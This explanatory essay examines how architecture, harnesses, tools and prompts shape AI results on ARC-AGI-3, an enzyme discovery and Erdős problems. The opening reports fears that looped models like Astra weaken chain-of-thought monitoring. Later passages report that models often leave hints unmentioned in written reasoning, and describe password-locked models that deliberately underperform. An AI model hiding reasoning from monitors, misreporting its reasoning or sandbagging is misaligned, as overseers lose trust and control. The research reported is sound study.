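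Safety researchers reacted strongly because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to catch it misbehaving, and a model that does more of its reasoning between tokens may write less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) reports that several experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the method and taking it further.

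Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and that he expected this monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's statement.

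Kahn presents recurrent depth as a fact, but in early September the public evidence was still one anonymous source and a statement that neither confirmed nor denied it. Pachocki promised more details later. OpenAI had not said which layers repeat, how many times, or whether Astra ran more loops in training than it does in use. GPT-4's depth is also secret, so outsiders can't convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers. Kahn adds that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Schwethelm and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for training, since their looped model took more computing power to train than an ordinary one that performed equally well.

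### Why a looped model need not be deeper

The report and Pachocki's statement could both be true. Depth depends on how many layers a token passes through, whether or not those layers have different weights. If a model has 40 distinct layers and runs the middle 20 twice, each token passes through 60 layers, so the model has about the same opaque serial depth as an ordinary 60-layer model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* makes the same point by comparing 32 layers looped twice with 64 layers used once. Its author guesses that the looped version might even be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights limits what the network can compute.

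A factor of two could still matter. The post cites an estimate that adding 30 per cent more layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to add less than new layers do, as Schwethelm and colleagues found for text prediction.

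The important difference between the two designs is that a developer can change the number of loops after building a model, whereas an ordinary model's depth is fixed. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model with a loop "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Whether more loops would make the model more capable depends on its training. Huginn, which was trained with a widely varying number of loops, can make use of 64, while Ouro-1.4B and SanSi became less accurate when they ran more loops than in training. Greenblatt therefore asked whether a little more training would make extra loops useful in Astra.

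## What the prompt's content and the tools contribute

Adding loops changes the computation inside a network while the context stays the same. The opposite experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes what the context contains or how the harness manages it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported such an experiment in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day OpenAI launched Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

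### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, says the games avoid language and outside knowledge and that people can solve all of them. Players score higher by finishing the games and by taking fewer actions.

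A game has many moves, so it takes many requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the game, but the model has to select what to keep in its notes. If it works something out and doesn't write it down, it may have to work it out again. Astra developed a shorthand for its notes. One note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced.

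The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the model's developer designed, according to ARC Prize's testing policy. For Astra, it preserved the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. It also compacted long conversations, which generally means replacing older parts with a summary. The table shows Astra's percentage scores at different reasoning-effort settings and the difference between the two harnesses in percentage points.

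| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, so the gap between them reflects both the harness and the effort. At the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter added from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. Changing the effort made a difference of up to 45 points in the Standard harness and about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve. There is therefore no single figure for how much either the harness or the effort contributes.

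Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting, for example $17,332 instead of $26,098 at maximum effort. They also used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. A likely reason is that the model spent less time rebuilding what it had already worked out. Preserved reasoning can't fully explain the gain either, because the score still rose by 61.5 points with effort set to "none", when there should have been little reasoning to preserve. A fuller record of earlier moves and their results may have mattered more at that setting, but ARC Prize doesn't report a run with only one of the two features, so we can't tell whether it did.

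TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the record to the harness, noting that Astra with no reasoning effort in one harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the other by 34 points. But the harness doesn't appear to have contained any knowledge of the games. In a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. TNW adds that any developer can use the same features. The rules, goals and plans that the harness preserved all came from the model's own play, so the score of 99.9 per cent depended on both the model and the harness.

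Changing the model while keeping the same harness also makes a large difference. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which changes both the model and the harness. These comparisons lack a score for Sol in the Provider Adapter harness. If Sol scored 10 per cent there, the harness would mainly help a model that already produced information worth keeping. If it scored 90, most of Astra's lead would disappear once both models had good memory.

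There is some evidence that a weaker model can gain just as much. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says it raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. The developer is describing its own product, though, and a harness can do much more than provide memory. Extra software also doesn't always help. In a contest on the same games, one winning entry built on GPT-OSS-120B got its best score with all of its extra software turned off, according to ARC Prize.

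It isn't obvious which harness measures Astra's ability more fairly. People remember their own thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter gives the model something every human player has. But ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its visible notes, and the Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms. Whichever is fairer, most of what changed between the harnesses was the model's access to its own past, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when the context adds something new from outside.

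### Search engines and programs

Tools can bring in new information or do part of the computation. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. A route-finding program can search thousands of routes exactly, which the model might do slowly or badly in text. But the model had to understand the game well enough to write the program. ARC Prize says the results should be understood as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

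Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists, allows a more direct comparison. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a score of 37.5 per cent without tools and 45.8 per cent with search and code execution. With the same weights, the model answered about a fifth more questions correctly when it had tools. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives only the score with tools, 57.2 per cent, so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed.

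Even comparing scores with and without tools doesn't show what the tools did. A calculator or program carries out steps the model has specified, while a search engine might supply a missing fact, a method from a similar problem, or a page that contains the answer. If the aim is to test whether a model can come up with an unusual approach, retrieving a page with the answer would make the result worthless, but looking up a missing fact might be harmless. A log of every search and page returned would be more informative than the total score.

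Retrieved material can also be wrong for the task. Anthropic warns that an agent working in biology may take coordinates from the wrong version of a genome or treat an incomplete genome as complete. Such mistakes can invalidate its conclusions, and a more capable network won't necessarily detect them, because the data may look normal.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

The contribution of the context is harder to judge when outsiders can see only part of it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced the discovery of a new system in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.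 Anthropic called the system ART and said Claude had found it with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

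Zimmer reports in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic's scientists didn't publish their exact prompts, but said they asked the agents to look for reverse transcriptases and gave them five examples. SMARTmania's Czech report *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that the instructions suggested looking for undescribed partner genes right beside the enzyme and didn't mention repeats.

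Nearly 950 agents, all running Claude Mythos 5, then spent 21 hours on a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins. They used more than 210 million tokens and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. During this work, a supervising agent told another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. It wrote that the region was "spectacular" because it could see an array of repeats, possibly like CRISPR. Afterwards, it counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, and compared the array with known systems and the scientific literature.

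The people who wrote the prompt suggested where to look but apparently not what to look for. By the time an agent noticed the repeats, its context also contained the DNA itself and a much more specific instruction from another agent. The discovery depended heavily on that context, since no model could have seen repeats in a sequence it hadn't read. But the discovery was still the model's own, because the DNA had been available to anyone with access to the database, and the valuable step was recognising that something in it was odd.

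Anthropic's account of the research, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), attributes this step to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. If so, the network detected the pattern directly instead of relying on a program written to find repeats. But the signals don't explain why the supervising agent chose that stretch of DNA, which matters because of the argument that followed the announcement.

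Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years. He told Zimmer that they had identified the RNA array and the associated protein more than a year earlier but hadn't published their findings. They had, however, discussed them with Claude. Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons, and his group had shared an unpublished analysis of a 2022 experiment. Anthropic's agents later used the raw data from that experiment too. In a statement to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in Claude'u virüslerin genetik kodu ile çalışmaya başladı*, he said that the two groups had made the same finding and were not just studying related proteins.

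Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says he can't be sure his work played a part. Zimmer reports that the New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research. These records support his account of what he shared, but they can't show what Anthropic did with it.

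Neither side says that Mestre's findings were in the agents' context. Claude could read his drafts in the conversations where he shared them, but a draft could have influenced a separate run months later only if it had entered the training data or reached the agents through some other source. One public source is a patent that ReNegade Therapeutics, a company Mestre had advised, filed in 2023. It covers some of the enzymes, but probably not the repeats, since he says his group found those later.

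As with the lookup table, changing the prompt wouldn't show whether the model had memorised the connection between these enzymes and the repeats. A better check would be to run the agents on a version of the database with the repeats scrambled. If the agents still singled out this family and described an array beside it, they would have to be relying on something they had learned.

Independent discovery is quite possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford had described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Mestre also accepts that coincidences happen when many people in a field do similar work. The public evidence shows that Claude recognised repeats its prompt hadn't mentioned, but we have only Anthropic's word on whether Claude already knew of them.

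### Hints, retrieved pages and worked examples

Controlled experiments avoid much of this uncertainty, because the experimenters know what they added to the context. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39 per cent.

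A transcript that never mentions a source is therefore weak evidence that the source had no influence. Yoon and colleagues use session transcripts to show how Claude identified the enzyme family. These transcripts are good evidence of what the agents read and did, but weaker evidence of why an agent found one stretch of DNA worth examining. The models in the hint experiment are older than Mythos 5 and may have been worse at reporting what influenced them, but we can't assume the problem has gone away.

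Retrieved documents can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know. In *Sufficient Context* (2025), Joren, Zhang and colleagues sorted retrieved passages by whether they contained enough information to answer the question. Gemma, Google's open model, answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient ones. The insufficient passages seem to have made the model more likely to answer, even though they lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. A test that only compares results with and without search would average this harm with the benefit of useful passages.

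Worked examples have a mixed record too. Early language models often needed a few examples in the prompt to give the right kind of answer. In Huginn, the looped model described earlier, examples also increased the number of useful loops. But the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 report says that examples consistently worsened the model's performance, and it recommends simply describing the problem and the required format instead. The model had already learned through training to reason at length, and short worked solutions may have led it to copy their style or method when it would have done better on its own.

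Content can mislead a model without resembling an answer. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for short, irrelevant sentences that would make models fail at mathematics when added to a problem. They found these sentences using DeepSeek V3, then tried them on stronger reasoning models. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The remark is far too short for its length to explain the effect, and it gives no false information about the problem. Because the researchers searched for sentences that caused failures, the result shows how much harm an irrelevant remark can do rather than the usual effect of one.

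### When the context leads back to a familiar method

Context can make the usual idea more likely, which may be its worst effect for someone hoping for an unusual one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, rewrote competition problems and well-known puzzles so that the standard solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often overrode the changed condition and solved the familiar version. For example, a puzzle about crossing a bridge in pairs becomes trivial if everyone can cross together, but a model may still produce the schedule that the original requires. In problems like these, all but a few words suggest the familiar method.

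An open research problem could have the same effect. Its statement uses the vocabulary of earlier papers, and a search returns those papers. In the Erdős case, retrieving ten papers would have put ten examples of the usual opening into the context, which might have made it harder for GPT-5.4 Pro to begin differently. This gives some support to the commenter who thought Price's ban on searching was the key, though not for the reason he gave. This is a guess, because the model had probably already learned from many of those papers in training. The same ban would also make a problem impossible to solve if it needed a fact that appears only in a recent paper.

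The instructions for the enzyme search could have gone wrong in a similar way. Yoon and colleagues point out that conventional searches sort their results by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything unusual outside those features. If Anthropic's scientists had told the agents to report only partner genes, an agent that followed the instruction strictly might have ignored the repeats. The actual instructions guided the agents to the right neighbourhood but left them free to report something nobody had asked for.

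### Supplying an idea or triggering a skill

A prompt can raise a model's score by supplying an idea or by making the model use a skill it already had. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues isolated the second effect in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The password contained no information about any task, but adding it could turn a poor answer into a good one. The skill was entirely in the weights, though someone who saw only the scores with and without the password might conclude that the prompt had supplied the solution.

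Ordinary encouragement is much less reliable than a password. In *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You—But Will You Care?* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested threats and promises of tips. These generally had no significant effect on a model's overall score on difficult questions, though they sometimes changed results on individual questions substantially, for better or worse. So if a user adds a request for creativity and gets a brilliant answer to one problem, the request may have helped, but it might have made the answer to the next problem worse.

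An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding the same sentence to the prompts for many unrelated problems. A fixed sentence can't contain the particular idea that each problem needs. If "the proof may need non-trivial, novel and creative elements" raised the success rate across a hundred open problems, it would be triggering a skill or a habit, perhaps the habit of rejecting the first approach the model finds. "Use the von Mangoldt function" would probably help with a few of those problems and waste time on the rest, because it supplies a choice of method.

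Some prompts supply part of the reasoning and leave the rest to the model. The suggestion to look beside the enzyme is useful for many enzyme families, not just ART, but it does tell the agents something about where discoveries tend to be. A hint about the von Mangoldt function would give the model the method but leave it to recall the function and carry out the proof. If the model then proved the Erdős theorem, it would deserve credit for the proof but not for choosing the method.

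## Where non-obvious proposals come from

A model that isn't given a method might recall it from an obscure paper, combine techniques that appear separately in many papers, try ideas until one works, or work it out by calculation. All four can lead to the same proof, so the proof alone is weak evidence of how the model found the method.

### Judging whether a proposal is non-obvious

A judge can apply the earlier definition of a non-obvious proposal by checking the context, the list of standard methods, and the result.

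To check the context, the judge should read everything the model received, including search results and messages from other agents. In the enzyme search, this includes the instruction to examine one stretch of DNA. Price's prompt for the Erdős problem passes this check because it doesn't name a method.

The judge should list the standard methods before seeing the answer, because ideas tend to look more obvious once someone has explained them. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says that an AI solution often amazes experts at first, but closer inspection convinces them that an expert given the right small hint would have found it quite easily. They may be right, though hindsight may be misleading them. For the Erdős problem, a list written in advance would have started with dividing by the largest prime factor, which is not the method the model's proof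 uses.

The approach also has to be useful. A computer can check whether a finished proof is correct if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Partial progress is harder to judge. Gowers finds that GPT-5.6 Pro often produces a supposed reduction of an open problem to a narrower question, which sounds promising at first but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress. A judge could count a partial idea as useful only if it leads to something checkable, such as a better bound.

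A proposal can pass every check even if the model copied it. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a model's solution to Erdős problem 333, believing that no person had solved it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user found a solution in a 1977 paper by Erdős. The model may have worked out its own argument or reproduced his. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) describes ChatGPT's early help with Erdős problems as mostly a "souped-up literature search", though it produced an original proof in at least two cases.

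### Four routes to one proof

The four origins can be hard to tell apart, as in the proof of Erdős problem 1196, the problem Price gave to GPT-5.4 Pro. The proof uses a random chain that divides a number *n* by *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*.

Suppose a forgotten paper had used the same chain for another purpose. A model that recalled the paper would only have to recognize that the chain fits. Its answer would probably share arbitrary details with the paper, such as notation, and repeated runs would tend to give the same argument. A model whose training data ended before the paper appeared would do much worse. Specialists know of no such paper, but they can't search all of the model's training data.

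Recombination does not require such a paper. Mathematicians had long used chains of divisors, and it is a textbook result that the values of Λ over the divisors of *n* add up to log *n*. Dividing each value by log *n* therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1, as a random chain requires. If the model found the chain this way, it combined ingredients from different sources, none of which contained them all. A model that had never seen one of the ingredients would be unlikely to make the connection.

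Search requires less insight. The model could list possible rules, such as dividing by the largest prime factor, the smallest, or a random one, and test each by calculating how often the reversed chain passes through a large *n*. Its written reasoning would then contain many abandoned rules, and giving it more attempts would steadily raise its chance of success. Search works only if the model, or a program or person checking its work, can recognise the right rule.

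The model could also calculate the rule from a requirement. Suppose it decides to divide *n* by *q* with probability *w*(*q*)/log *n*, without knowing what the weights *w*(*q*) should be. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the weights of all the divisors of *n* must add up to log *n*. This determines the weights one at a time:

- For *n* = 1, *w*(1) = log 1 = 0.
- For *n* = 2, *w*(1) + *w*(2) = log 2, so *w*(2) = log 2.
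- For *n* = 3, *w*(1) + *w*(3) = log 3, so *w*(3) = log 3.
- For *n* = 4, *w*(1) + *w*(2) + *w*(4) = log 4, so *w*(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2.
- For *n* = 6, *w*(1) + *w*(2) + *w*(3) + *w*(6) = log 6, so *w*(6) = 0.

These are the values of Λ, and the model would have reached them without recalling the function. A proposal built this way should appear only after the results it depends on, and changing one of those results should change it. Splitting the tokens among many short attempts, the test suggested earlier, should also make success less likely.

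Real discoveries probably mix these origins. For example, the calculation above begins by choosing log *n* as the total. A model might take that choice from the logarithm in the problem's weights or recall it from a similar argument. Gowers writes that if a model has an idea that seems to require deep thought, we can never be sure that it did the thinking, because it may have found a similar argument in the literature and relied on someone else's thinking.

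The public facts about Price's run fit recombination, search and calculation about equally well. Quanta Magazine reports that he and Barreto had been giving models batches of Erdős problems since December 2025. Even if the model solved problem 1196 on its first attempt, that solution was one success among many problems they had tried.

### Tasks that need a plan before the first word

Researchers can control what a model has seen if they invent the task themselves. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small artificial tasks with many acceptable answers, where an original answer requires planning. In some, the model has to discover a new connection in an abstract network of facts, as people do in wordplay and analogies. In others, it has to construct a new pattern, as someone might when designing a mathematics problem.

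Tasks such as inventing a riddle need a plan. To write "What has keys but can't open locks?", the author has to think of a piano before writing "keys", although "piano" comes last. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct text before it. When it predicts "piano", it can already infer the answer from the question, so it can learn to solve riddles without learning to invent them.

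Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to too much memorising. On their tasks, two methods that train a model on several tokens at once produced more diverse and original answers. The first is teacherless training, in which the model predicts a whole answer without seeing the correct earlier tokens. The second is diffusion, in which the model refines all the tokens of an answer together. Next-token training can still produce planning, since Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before starting the line.

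Nagarajan and colleagues also tried putting random noise into the input, which they call seed-conditioning, instead of relying on the random draw of each token. This worked about as well as the usual method and sometimes better. One possible reason is that the network can use the noise to choose a whole plan at the start, rather than choosing randomly at each token. Like filler tokens, the noise can change what the model proposes without containing anything about the problem.

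### When the familiar method stops working

A model may apply a method well without being able to tell when to abandon it. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems inspired by Margaret Boden's typology of creativity, distinguishes three ways a test problem can differ from the training problems. It may be a harder case for the same method, require a combination of methods, or need a different way of thinking.

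One of its training problems asks how many different five-letter words can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. A model can solve this by listing the six possible choices of letters, which give 10 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 30 + 30 = 130 words.

Now suppose the question is how many arrangements of all seven letters don't have the three c's in a row. Listing cases would be slow. It is easier to count all 210 arrangements and subtract the 30 in which the c's are together, which leaves 180. A model trained only to list cases would have to work out that counting the excluded arrangements is easier.

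According to *OMEGA*, most large collections of mathematics problems mix topics and difficulty levels, which makes it hard to identify the skill behind a right answer. Controlled problems help, but the experimenter usually controls only the last stage of training. A language model's earlier training probably included thousands of solutions that count by subtraction, so if the model switches to that method, it may have recalled it instead of inventing it.

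*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. He would ask a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture, but their proof relies on theory developed long after Ramanujan stated it. A prover that succeeded would have had to develop a great deal of theory itself. Failure would be less informative, because almost any mathematician would also fail under those conditions.

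### Whether training adds ideas or makes them likelier

If a model finds an unusual approach once in a thousand attempts, a test that gives it one attempt will almost certainly miss it. Researchers therefore use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The choice of *k* can reverse a comparison between two models. Imagine ten problems, each of which a model solves 5 per cent of the time. After further training, it solves six of them 60 per cent of the time and never solves the other four. These are its average scores:

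| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt. But the original model does better with 18 or more attempts, because training removed the model's small chance of solving the last four problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of reversal in real models. It compares base models, which have learned to predict text, with versions trained further by rewarding answers that a program could verify. Across several model families and tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. The paper also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that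 the trained versions used. It concludes that this kind of reinforcement learning makes existing approaches more likely but doesn't add new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's output did add new patterns of reasoning.

On this view, the base model already has the ingredients of an unusual proof, and reinforcement learning makes it practical to find them. Reinforcement learning could also make some unusual approaches harder to find. If a familiar method earns most of the rewards, the model will use it more often, which leaves less probability for other methods.

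This conclusion calls for caution because a large *k* makes guessing more likely to succeed when only the final answer counts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, a thousand random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Part of a base model's advantage may therefore come from bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

Any claim that the base model already contained an approach should also include the probability that the model would produce it, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. If it gave each token of a thousand-token proof a probability of one half, it would produce that exact proof about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Many versions of the proof may be acceptable, which improves the odds, but the model may still be so unlikely to produce any of them that nobody would ever see one.

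*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if it uses a curriculum. A curriculum is a planned order of problems, usually from easy to hard. The order could matter because a model gets no reward from a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from it. If easier problems teach the model a step that harder ones need, it may start to solve some of the harder ones and learn from them too. Both papers could then be right about the training they studied.

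A mathematician may not care much whether training gives a model a new ability or makes it much more likely to use one it already has. At $300 per attempt, a proof that the model finds once in a thousand attempts costs $300,000 on average. If training raises its chance to one in three, the average cost falls to $900.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, so the models could not copy a known solution. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, so it could not score by guessing. Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, chose only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

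Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

The models had no internet access, but they could use programming tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The papers may not have helped much, because in an earlier test on other open conjectures, Adamczewski found that neither the papers nor the more elaborate agent software improved accuracy over a basic agent.

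These scores probably underestimate how often a model finds a good idea, because it also has to write the whole proof in Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's earlier solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

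Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, and the total cost was over $220,000.

| Problem | Question | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How tightly can whole numbers be packed if all their subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
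| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if every finite part is very nearly two-colourable? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates can occur when a graph must avoid a given pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

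Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If its chance of success had been 7 per cent on every problem, the probability of solving problem 74 in all six attempts would have been about one in seven million. Some problems were clearly much easier for Astra than others. But the failures are weak evidence about any single problem, because a model that solves a problem half the time will still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

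The repeated solutions also contain evidence against simple recall. After what they call a superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Problem 126 required proving that the number of primes grows faster than log *n*, where *n* is the size of the set. The three arguments gave lower bounds of *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2), up to a constant factor. A model reproducing one forgotten paper would be more likely to give the same argument and exponent each time. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which could mean that Astra recalled the method or that this is the approach it naturally takes.

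The repeated successes on problem 74 also don't rule out search. Each successful attempt took between 5 and 19 hours, long enough for Astra to try and discard many ideas. An attempt in this test is one long run of the system, so we can infer little from the success rate about how often any single idea works.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus shows that how a search is organised can affect its cost. The Russian report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) says that the system solved 9 of 353 formally stated Erdős problems using several parallel agents and an evolutionary algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the underlying problems as unambiguously resolved. The DeepMind researchers later tried the nine with a simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. It solved them all, but at a higher cost on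 the hardest ones. The more complex search was therefore unnecessary for those nine, but they may have been the easiest of the 353.

The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, shows how short a non-obvious argument can be. The conjecture is about graphs, which are points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points.

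Astra's proof puts the *n* points in every possible order. For each order, it counts the points that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has *m* edges, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because either end of an edge can come first and the remaining points can follow in any order. If some tree is missing, an argument by induction shows that the same total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! gives

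*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2,

so a graph with more edges than this can't be missing any of the trees.

Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the first techniques students of this subject learn. Its use here is consistent with recombination, but Astra may have tried many other quantities before it found one worth counting, and the final proof doesn't include any failed attempts.

### What mathematicians think of the ideas

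Bloom doesn't regard every AI solution as a new idea. He and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for a few famous problems, including unit distance, and estimated in August 2026 that AI had solved only three to five problems as significant as those in his set.

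The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than a grid. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found an arrangement that does, using tools from algebraic number theory. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody had successfully applied those ideas to this problem before. The result therefore looks like a recombination of familiar tools across two distant fields. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found "interesting in itself", according to ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*. Within weeks, Will Sawin had improved the result, and a group including Bloom had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

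In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) sorts the main results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. His chief example of the former is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when certain polynomial formulas can be reversed. A mathematician announced in July that he had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. Schneier thinks the model combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. The counterexample was quick to check once found, which makes this kind of problem well suited to many attempts.

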